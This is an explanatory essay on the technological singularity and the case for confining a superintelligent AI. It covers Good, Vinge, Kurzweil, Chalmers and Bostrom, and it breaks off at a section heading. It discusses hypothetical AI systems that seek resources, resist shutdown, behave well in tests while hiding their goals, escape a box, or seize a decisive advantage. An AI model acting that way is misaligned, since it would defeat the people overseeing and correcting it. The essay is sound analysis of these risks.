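# The technological singularity and the case for confining a superintelligent AI

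## What the singularity, the intelligence explosion and AI boxing mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines drive change too fast, or in too strange a direction, for people to predict or steer it. The best-known version involves an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which an AI system becomes good enough at designing AI systems to build a better one, which then builds a better one still, until the result is far more intelligent than any person. AI boxing, or confinement, is a proposed precaution in which developers cut off or tightly limit the system's access to the outside world until they decide that it may act more freely.

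The worry behind AI boxing is about as old as the electronic computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it to a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. Turing asked where people would stand if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. He said they might keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected the species to feel humbled anyway.

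### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, turned the worry into an argument. In an essay on the first ultraintelligent machine, which later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

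Most of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual also beats everyone at designing machines. The explosion follows less directly. Each machine might design a better successor, but with each gain only half the size of the last. Gains of ten points, then five, then two and a half, and so on would never total twenty. Good's passage gives no reason to rule this out. But his definition is stricter than his argument requires. The loop depends only on skill at designing AI systems, so a system could start it while still being worse than people at poetry or diplomacy.

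Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. For example, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the passage as an epigraph in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and ended it just before the condition.

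The omitted clause is odd and important. On Good's account, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust it before they could rely on its advice. Good had offered a different solution in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he held that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He already foresaw the explosion in that report and thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Neither text proposes a box, and Good was not asking for delay. His better-known essay opens, as Gizmodo also notes, with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

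Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in *Technological Singularity* that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought the machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also quoted Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody built one in that time.

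### Three meanings of one word

Histories of the singularity include Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, who make different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted the discussion into three schools of thought and separated each school's fairly modest core claim from its strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

He called Kurzweil's school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the coming decades will bring more of it than past decades did. The strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that change accelerates because each stage of technology provides the tools for making the next, and because a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more effective. When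 one method is exhausted, another replaces it. By Kurzweil's count, integrated circuits were the fifth method to give computing its exponential growth.

Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period when technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and calculates that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress at the year 2000's rate. Smooth compounding gives closer to fifteen thousand, but the difference hardly affects his point. He expects the process to end with humans merging with their technology.

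Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. Yudkowsky named this meaning the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light reaches an observer. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that a world with smarter minds will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a world at all, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. A person who could always predict its moves would be playing chess at its level.

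Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel it, when they tried to extrapolate carefully and found that the future became unknowable only a few decades ahead. He listed four ways to get there: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

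The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the image before Vinge did, in a memorial article for his friend John von Neumann, one of the pioneers of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and daily life were changing faster and faster, as if heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had.

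This is a single sentence in which Ulam reports what von Neumann said. Kurzweil later printed it as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, and it does not mention machine intelligence. Vinge noticed this omission and thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. The remark is a forerunner of Vinge's image, but its subject is closer to Kurzweil's, and it does not support the idea of an intelligence explosion.

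The intelligence explosion is the last of the three meanings, and Yudkowsky listed himself beside Good as an advocate of it. The core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that produces minds smarter than the smartest humans creates a feedback loop. The minds need not be machines, since people with brain implants might design better brain implants. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This fills the gap in Good's argument. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, the first one yields ten in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements, and the rounds are still growing.

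Each of these meanings can apply without the others. If chips, drugs and batteries improved exponentially for a century with human engineers doing all the thinking, change would accelerate without any superhuman mind, and forecasters could do well by extrapolating past trends. If biologists raised the intellect of a few people far above today's range, but the method could not be repeated to raise intelligence further, nobody else could predict what those people would do, yet there would be no intelligence explosion. Technology may also have been advancing slowly beforehand. An intelligence explosion could likewise follow decades of stagnation if someone stumbled on the right design. Its outcome might even be broadly predictable, just as a spectator who cannot guess any of a strong chess program's moves can still expect it to win.

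Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical growth of computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the period is predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that progress will keep its old pace, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil comes close to doing this when he forecasts that by the end of the century nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. He also rejects the limit to prediction outright, because he thinks people can abstract well enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

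The scheme classifies claims better than people, because one person can make more than one kind of claim. Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones in ever less time, which is Good's loop, and Kurzweil imagines a thousand enhanced scientists whose first project is to make themselves smarter. The distinctions still help to interpret current claims. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, and he described it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change. Someone could agree with him and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will ever occur.

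### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity has no finite value, as with 1/x when x shrinks to zero. In physics, the term applies to the center of a black hole. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) explains that the equations of relativity generate only infinities there, and describes this as a sign that the existing model of reality no longer holds.

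Exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that doubles at fixed intervals has a finite value on every date. Kurzweil tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The whole board comes to about 18 million trillion grains, which is enormous but finite. Exponential growth does still surprise people. In another of Kurzweil's examples, lily pads cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it.

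Hyperbolic growth is different. The doubling times themselves shrink, and they shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Take a quantity that needs eight years for its first doubling, four for the next, then two, one, and half a year. However many terms one adds, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on never gets past 16. Here it is beside a quantity that simply doubles every eight years:

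| Year | Exponential: doubles every 8 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 14 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 15.5 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 16 | 4 | no finite value |

An observer who looked only at the start and end of the first eight years could not tell the two apart. The right-hand column is 16/(16 − t), where t is the year, so it again follows the curve 1/x, with x as the time remaining.

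Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how the rate of increase depends on size. In the exponential case, the yearly increase is proportional to the quantity, dx/dt = kx, so the percentage rate stays constant. In the hyperbolic example, the increase is proportional to the square of the quantity, dx/dt = x²/16, so the percentage rate rises as the quantity does. With any power above 1, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. The idea understandably appeals to people who think about an intelligence explosion, in which AI research produces better researchers. Whether AI research would follow such a curve depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

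Shrinking doubling times are not enough to make a quantity infinite by a finite date. If the doublings took 8 years, then 8/2, 8/3, 8/4 and so on, the total time would pass 16 years during the fourth doubling and keep increasing without limit, so the quantity would never become infinite. Kurzweil reads his computing data as showing this milder kind of growth. The computing speed that a given sum of money buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, when he was writing. He calls this exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth, which outruns any ordinary exponential but always stays finite.

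Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity. Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite, and that history will only appear to break to people who have not enhanced themselves. In Yudkowsky's strong version, intelligence surges until it hits physical limits. Chips, energy and matter are finite, so if a hyperbola fitted to real data reaches infinity in a certain year, it is sensible to conclude that the equation will have stopped describing the world by then. The mathematical analogy does not settle how high the curve will get before that happens.

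### Superintelligence, self-improvement, takeoff and the box

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all kinds of thinking. This is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which requires it to exceed them in all kinds. A system could be superintelligent because it thinks faster or because it thinks better. Vinge called a humanlike mind that runs much faster "weak superhumanity" and something more profound "strong superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight.

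Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, which then does the same. A programmer using an AI tool to write part of the next AI tool is only a partial example, because the process still depends on a person, who may be its slowest part. The process can also involve more or less of the economy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Software improvements have the shortest delays, since each round involves training a new model, while a round of chip production may involve building a new factory. An intelligence explosion might require improvements in software alone, in both software and chip technology, or in all three. Forethought calls the last case a full-stack intelligence explosion.

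Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Vinge wondered about the state of the world a month or two, or a day or two, after the event, while others think in years or decades. The speed of takeoff is independent of when it starts, so someone can expect human-level AI very soon and a slow takeoff afterwards. Recursive self-improvement could also be slow, for example if each round had to wait for new factories.

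AI boxing means running a system with its access to the outside world cut off or tightly limited. It leaves the system's aims unchanged, whereas Good's 1959 proposal was to give machines the right aims. It also differs from Turing's power switch, which stops a machine that may already have acted. Vinge used "confinement" more broadly to include rules built into the machine's mind, while the narrower sense covers restrictions outside it.

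A perfectly sealed box would be useless because nobody could learn anything from the system inside, so proposals leave some channel through which people can read its results. Vinge attributes an early proposal of this kind to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for nanotechnology, who argued that people could confine superhuman devices and still examine and safely use their results. Vinge thought this impractical.

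### Which meaning gives boxing its point

The idea of an intelligence explosion suggests which AI system to box and when the box must be ready. The system is the one that starts the loop of AI designing better AI, whether that is Good's ultraintelligent machine or a narrower system with enough skill at AI design. The box must be ready before the loop can run without people. On the strong version of the claim, the system would surpass its keepers soon afterwards, and they would then be designing a box for something better at design than they are.

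Accelerating change alone provides neither a system to confine nor a deadline for confining it. In Kurzweil's picture, many people and companies improve many technologies and eventually merge with them, so it is hard to say what anyone would isolate or from whom. An exponential curve also has no special point that could serve as a deadline, because it has the same shape everywhere once the scale is adjusted. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but this apparent bend moves when the chart is redrawn with a longer axis. A person who believed only in accelerating change might want better regulation or faster institutions, but a box would not obviously help.

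Vinge places the limit to prediction at the first mind above the human level. People have a reason to be careful at that point, because they cannot work out beforehand what such a mind will do. But three of his four routes involve human beings, as users of a network, partners of a machine or people with improved brains, so confining the result would mean confining people. The builders of a box would also have difficulty, because they cannot foresee what they have to contain.

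The case for boxing is clearer for some versions of the intelligence explosion than for others. If software improvements are enough, the whole process could in principle take place in one company's data centres, so it is at least possible to say what would need to be confined. A full-stack explosion would involve chip designers, factories and their suppliers, so there would be no single machine to confine, though the delays in building factories would probably give people more time.

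## The view that confinement must be ready before an explosion begins

If an explosion could run inside one company's data centres, someone has to decide when to build the box. People who want it ready beforehand reason roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will come to exceed the best human minds by a wide margin.
2. The passage from human level to that point may be too short for anyone to design safeguards along the way.
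3. A system that got far enough ahead could overpower everyone else.
4. High intelligence does not guarantee acceptable goals.
5. Most goals give a system reason to keep power and resources.
6. Good behaviour while a system is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.
7. People could not undo the mistake of freeing the wrong system.

The conclusion is that people should restrict such a system before they know its aims, and should have the means to do so before the explosion starts. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others, and it can hold without at least one of them.

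### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in steps, so that a critic has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

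In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. His conclusion could therefore be true even if going from human-level AI to AI++ took fifty years, which would leave plenty of time to build a box. He also thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, but the urgency of confinement depends on that guess rather than on his main argument.

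Chalmers bases his argument that AI will arrive partly on evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, object that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. That seems right for confinement, because a system's power to do harm depends on what it does.

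The step from AI to AI+ requires a method of building AI that people can easily improve, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. Learning algorithms qualify, since people can usually improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Human reproduction does not, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain does not qualify either, because making the simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Even with an extendible method, the step would fail if human intelligence were close to the highest possible level, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached that level so recently.

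The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. The thesis has to hold for only one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

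Chalmers thinks the most serious structural threat to the thesis is diminishing returns, the possibility that Good's passage left open. He replies that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on design. The gap between Turing and an average person, for instance, was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This comparison is weak support because it shows only that one gain in ability can produce one impressive invention. For the thesis to hold, each invention must also make the next one at least as easy.

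Computer chess provides some evidence against the proportionality thesis. Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, found that computing capacity and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially for more than thirty years, while the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in nearly a straight line. If better AI designers also needed exponentially growing inputs to make linear gains, the thesis would be doubtful.

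How much the chess example weakens the argument for an explosion depends on how intelligence is measured. A lead of 100 Elo points means that the stronger player should win about 64 percent of the time, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. If ratings rise linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. He asks for a measure that fits our intuitive idea of intelligence, but we have little intuition about whether one mind is twice or ten times as intelligent as another. Chess programs also did not write their successors, so the example shows how effort turns into skill but leaves open what happens when a program's skill helps to improve the next program.

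Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself (he suggests programming) and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. This version is useful for thinking about confinement because it separates the explosion from the danger. Skill at programming AI systems might explode while skill at military strategy or at influencing people improves only a little. Chalmers leaves open how strongly these abilities are correlated, but he adds that a superb designer with poor strategic skills might still be able to design a superb strategist.

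A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples include nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a loss of interest and active prevention by governments. He does not define a defeater as "anything that prevents a singularity", since that would reduce the argument to the claim that a singularity will happen unless it doesn't. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they limit the capacity itself.

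He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational: people or AI systems choose not to build the next generation. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

Chalmers argues that superintelligence will arise if nobody intervenes, not that it is inevitable. Confinement is one way to intervene, so one can accept his argument and still have reason to confine an AI. A box that kept the system inside from building successors would itself be a defeater.

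### The speed explosion

None of this establishes that the passage would be quick. The simplest argument for a quick one concerns the speed of thought. Chalmers credits it to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who published a version in 1985, and quotes a shorter version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the people who design computers. Once AI systems as capable as humans do that work, they need two years for the first doubling. They now run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total is

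2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

This gives a reason for the hyperbolic curve described in the previous section. Chalmers combines this speedup with a 10 percent gain in intelligence per step. After ten steps, the machines would be about a thousand times faster and 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start, and both quantities would become infinite about a day and a half later. Physical limits would prevent this, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them.

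The example depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of the machines' own working time. This includes two claims. The first is that faster thinking speeds up every part of the work. Suppose instead that each new generation of chips also needs three months in a factory, however fast the machines think. The steps then take 27 months, 15 months, 9 months and so on, but never less than three months. Speed would still eventually double roughly four times a year, which is extraordinary, but it would never become infinite.

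The second claim is that doublings do not get harder. If each one took twice as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take two calendar years. If each took one and a half times as much work, each doubling would still be quicker than the last, but the whole series would take eight years instead of four.

Yudkowsky gave up the example long ago. The 1996 article, which predicted a singularity by 2021, was later labeled "obsolete". In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much faster chips would improve if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the design. He did not think computing speed was the bottleneck in their research. Unlike human engineers with faster computers, engineers who are themselves computers would also think faster. But both groups would have to wait for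 factories, tests and suppliers, and the earlier example leaves out these delays.

### Bostrom's account of takeoff

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave a more general account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He describes its speed with a simple equation:

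rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of that effort.

The equation is true more or less by definition, so the growth it predicts depends on how the two terms behave. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and the power it applies is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic. If it doubles instead, the increases in the two terms cancel and intelligence grows linearly. The same self-improving machine could therefore produce an explosion or only steady growth, depending on recalcitrance.

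Bostrom expected optimization power to rise sharply around the human level. Success would attract money and researchers, and after a point he calls the crossover, the system would contribute more to its own improvement than everybody else did. He also thought recalcitrance might be low, because a project could buy much more hardware and a system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the whole internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

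Readers of the book found the case for low recalcitrance weak. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why a system that could read very quickly would not have read most of the internet before reaching the human level. The same objection applies to hardware, since a project that could gain a lot by buying computers would already have bought them. Another participant suggested that systems below the human level might be unable to use these resources at all, but participants recognised that this replaces one unexplained jump with another.

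The critics have the stronger argument here. Companies now train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet long before the models match people at everything, and they spend as much on hardware as they can raise. A system that reaches the human level will therefore already have drawn on both the text and the hardware spending. The argument for a fast takeoff then has to rest on the system's own contribution to research. The reading group wanted numbers for this too, because the effort behind many technologies increases without any one project coming to rival the rest of the world.

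On Bostrom's account, the need for advance preparation depends on the speed of the takeoff. Governments could watch the early stages of a thirty-year takeoff, argue about them and pass laws, but in a three-day takeoff the only safeguards would be those that already existed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that an explosion will leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, and therefore recommends preparing in advance. People who are unsure which kind of takeoff to expect have some reason to prepare for the fast one, because a box that is ready too late is useless, which is worse than wasting money on one that is ready too early. This assumes that an early box would still suit the system that eventually arrives, which nobody can guarantee.

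### What a lead would be worth

Speed also affects how dangerous a single system could become. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to permit "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. If one project is a month ahead of its nearest rival and takeoff lasts a week, its system becomes superintelligent while every other system is still near the human level. The same lead would give the project very little advantage if takeoff lasted thirty years.

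In the comments on Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, another session of the reading group, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. He noted that even if its productivity rose 10,000 times, making it equivalent to ten trillion dollars, it would have only a modest share of the world's output. With a thousandfold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant objected that the system could steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of a suddenly dominant company than such a company was to get away with robbing the world. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

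In the group's discussion, one participant believed that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities while it alone had the atomic bomb. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might not have been decisive. The United States did not try. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that much of what holds people back in such a position would not apply to an AI. For example, most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued twice the resources exactly twice as much would accept the bet at any odds better than even.

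Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slower takeoff could produce the same advantage, but he later added a note saying that the original argument contained a big mistake, so it is weak support here. The argument was based on an analogy with the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo thought that a great power thirty years ahead of all the others in that era could have taken over the world. If AI made history run ten times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it ran a hundred times faster, about four months should be.

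People who want their own country to win an AI race often accept something close to Bostrom's premise. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* mentions Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has written of the "robust military superiority" that powerful AI might provide. If AI could give a government that kind of power over its rivals, it is hard to rule out that an uncontrolled system could use the power for itself.

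The case for confinement, however, does not require the premise that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage and dominate the world. That premise makes the argument more dramatic, but the weaker premise that a system could do serious harm would support most of the argument. An AI system that released a deadly pathogen or wrecked a continent's electricity supply would have done terrible damage even if it was destroyed in the process. A slow takeoff with many competing systems makes domination less likely, but it does not prevent this sort of disaster.

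### Intelligence and goals

The case for confinement assumes that people cannot count on a powerful system to have good intentions. Bostrom (2012) defends this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent system could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi. Bostrom thinks such goals would probably be easier to build in than a human-like set of values.

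The main philosophical objection comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If he was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, then an intelligence explosion would also be a moral explosion, with presumably benign results. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposing view, that a fully rational being could value anything at all, but says he cannot be certain.

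Bostrom replies by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Perhaps this makes him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays. In the same way, a system might fail to recognize moral truths and still be very good at achieving its goals, and that skill is what makes it dangerous.

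This reply works, but it also shows how narrow the thesis is. It is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones developers are likely to build. Nobody is trying to build a system whose goal is to count grains of sand. A system that has learned from human writing and been trained to be helpful may well be more likely to have decent goals than one picked at random from all possible minds. Bostrom's thesis gives no probability for this. The case for confinement needs the thesis only to show that a system isn't necessarily good because it is intelligent.

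### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue them. His list includes survival, preservation of present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate pi might therefore be harmful, because it could calculate more digits with more computers and none after someone switched it off.

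The researcher Stephen Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom rejects the word because it suggests urges like hunger. Most people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. An AI system could likewise protect itself without fearing death.

Even modest goals can have this result. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32, then to check the checking, and so on. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the system would continue if extra resources had no drawbacks and it had no better use for them.

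Bostrom lists exceptions to the thesis. An agent may have good reason to change its own goals, for example to convince others that it will keep a bargain. Grabbing resources may not be worthwhile for an agent with strong competitors, and expansion may not be worth the effort for one without efficient technology. The thesis is therefore strongest for a superintelligent system with no rivals, so it depends partly on the doubtful premise of a decisive advantage.

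A different objection is that developers could build systems that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no lasting goals. Such systems would have no reason to secure their future position. Chalmers agrees that they might be safer and would be a useful first step, but he doubts that this would be stable, because someone will eventually build systems with more autonomy, if only by simulating human brains. His reply has become easier to accept since then, as companies now market AI agents on their ability to pursue a task for hours without supervision. But a longer task is still far from an unlimited goal, and the argument is less convincing for a system that stops when its work is finished.

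Instrumental convergence implies that escaping a box would be useful to a system with almost any long-term goal, because the box limits its resources and leaves its keepers free to alter it or turn it off. This would be true even if the system were not hostile to anyone.

### Good behaviour before release

Bostrom explains why a period of good behaviour does not show that a system is safe to release. For an agent that people can still switch off, cooperation may be the best way to pursue any goal, including one that people would hate. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, might cooperate until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity. Its behaviour would then take what he calls "a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed.

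Tests of a system's goals are informative only if a system with unacceptable goals would behave differently in them from one with acceptable goals. Suppose people think there is an even chance that a system has acceptable goals, and that one with unacceptable goals would misbehave in half of all tests. Five clean tests would then lower the probability of unacceptable goals from 50 percent to about 3 percent. But if a system with unacceptable goals would also behave well in every test, because it could tell that misbehaving would end its chance of release, any number of clean tests would leave the probability at 50 percent.

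There are two good objections to this. One is that people can inspect an AI system's inner workings as well as its behavior, and Chalmers includes both in his description of observing a system in isolation. A reliable way to read a system's goals from its inner workings would solve the problem, but it would first have to be shown to work on systems that have reason to hide their goals. The other objection is that an early system might not be skilled enough to keep hiding its goals, in which case people could examine each generation before allowing the next. Chalmers proposes a similar "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first systems would strongly disvalue creating successors, so that people had time to study them.

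Chalmers calls this approach "very far from foolproof". A system might fail to pass its values on to its successor because of an unforeseen error, or it might have to build the successor in a hurry during a crisis. Some generation will also be the first able to fool its examiners, who would see its good behaviour as another success. Early tests are therefore worth having, but they lose their value at about the time the stakes become highest, and the examiners may not notice.

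### A mistake that nobody could undo

The last premise is that people could not make a superintelligent system safe by trial and error, as they usually do with dangerous technology. Engineers, for example, learn to build better bridges after some fall down. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI with space travel. If a spacecraft crashes on landing, its owners can try again after a few years and a few hundred million dollars. If people lose control of a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, everyone may die, leaving nobody to try again.

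The premise changes how people should treat small risks. Suppose that each release of an unexamined system carried a 1 percent chance of permanent disaster. Any one release might seem worth the risk, but after 69 of them the chance of at least one disaster would be just over half. With an ordinary technology, people would learn from the first accident how to avoid the next, and the risk would fall.

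One objection is that most failures will be small, because a flawed system will probably do something foolish while it is still too weak to do lasting harm, and people will correct it as they do other machines. This is surely true of many flaws, but it is least likely to be true of the one that worries Bostrom, which stays hidden while the system is weak. The objection also depends on the pace of takeoff. If each generation lasted ten years, people could learn a lot from its failures before the next one arrived, but a takeoff of a week would leave no time to learn. Someone who expects decades of gradual progress can reasonably reject the premise that confinement must be ready beforehand, or at least expect several chances to get it right.

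Caution can also do irreversible harm. Chalmers lists cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and people who died while a helpful system was confined could not be brought back. I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early. This is a fair argument against confining a system forever, but a weaker one against confining it for a period of study, unless the delay is very long or some other catastrophe is close.

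The book does not treat confinement as enough. On its website, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* says that AI researchers have almost no chance of success and that a race to superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever won it. Someone this sure of those claims should want nobody to build a superintelligence, and has little use for a plan to confine one. Preparing confinement in advance appeals to people who are less certain, who think the danger is real but also think that somebody will build the system or that its benefits might justify the attempt.

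### What follows from the premises

The seven premises support different parts of the conclusion. Those about goals, power and good behaviour would justify restricting any sufficiently capable system, even one that never improved itself. If an explosion would be quick, the restrictions have to exist before it begins, but if it would be slow, people could reasonably wait and design them for systems they understand better. A quick explosion is among the least secure of the premises, so the case for restricting a powerful system of unknown aims is stronger than the case for having everything ready before the first such system appears.

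Chalmers offers a modest version of this advice: even if developers have designed a system to be benign, they should verify that it is before allowing it "unfettered access to our world". This check is justified even if hostility seems unlikely, because the system's aims are uncertain and access is easy to grant later but may be impossible to take back.

None of the premises shows that a box would contain a superintelligent AI, and one gives a reason to doubt it, because a system that far exceeds the best human minds would presumably also exceed them at finding weaknesses in what they have built. Chalmers accepts this. He proposed that an intelligence explosion should take place in a sealed simulated world, but he thought that no such world could contain an AI++. He expected confinement to be useful in the early stages, when people might still study AI and AI+ systems without giving them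 control over anything. The length of takeoff therefore also affects how much people could learn from confinement. They could learn a good deal about the system inside the box if the early stages lasted years, but if those stages lasted days, they would have very little time to learn anything and would need the box to be ready in advance.

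## The view that no confinement would hold a superintelligence

Some people who accept the idea of an intelligence explosion see little point in trying to confine the resulting superintelligence. They agree that it would be dangerous and that nobody could be sure of its aims, but they don't believe anyone could keep it confined.

### Vinge's prisoner

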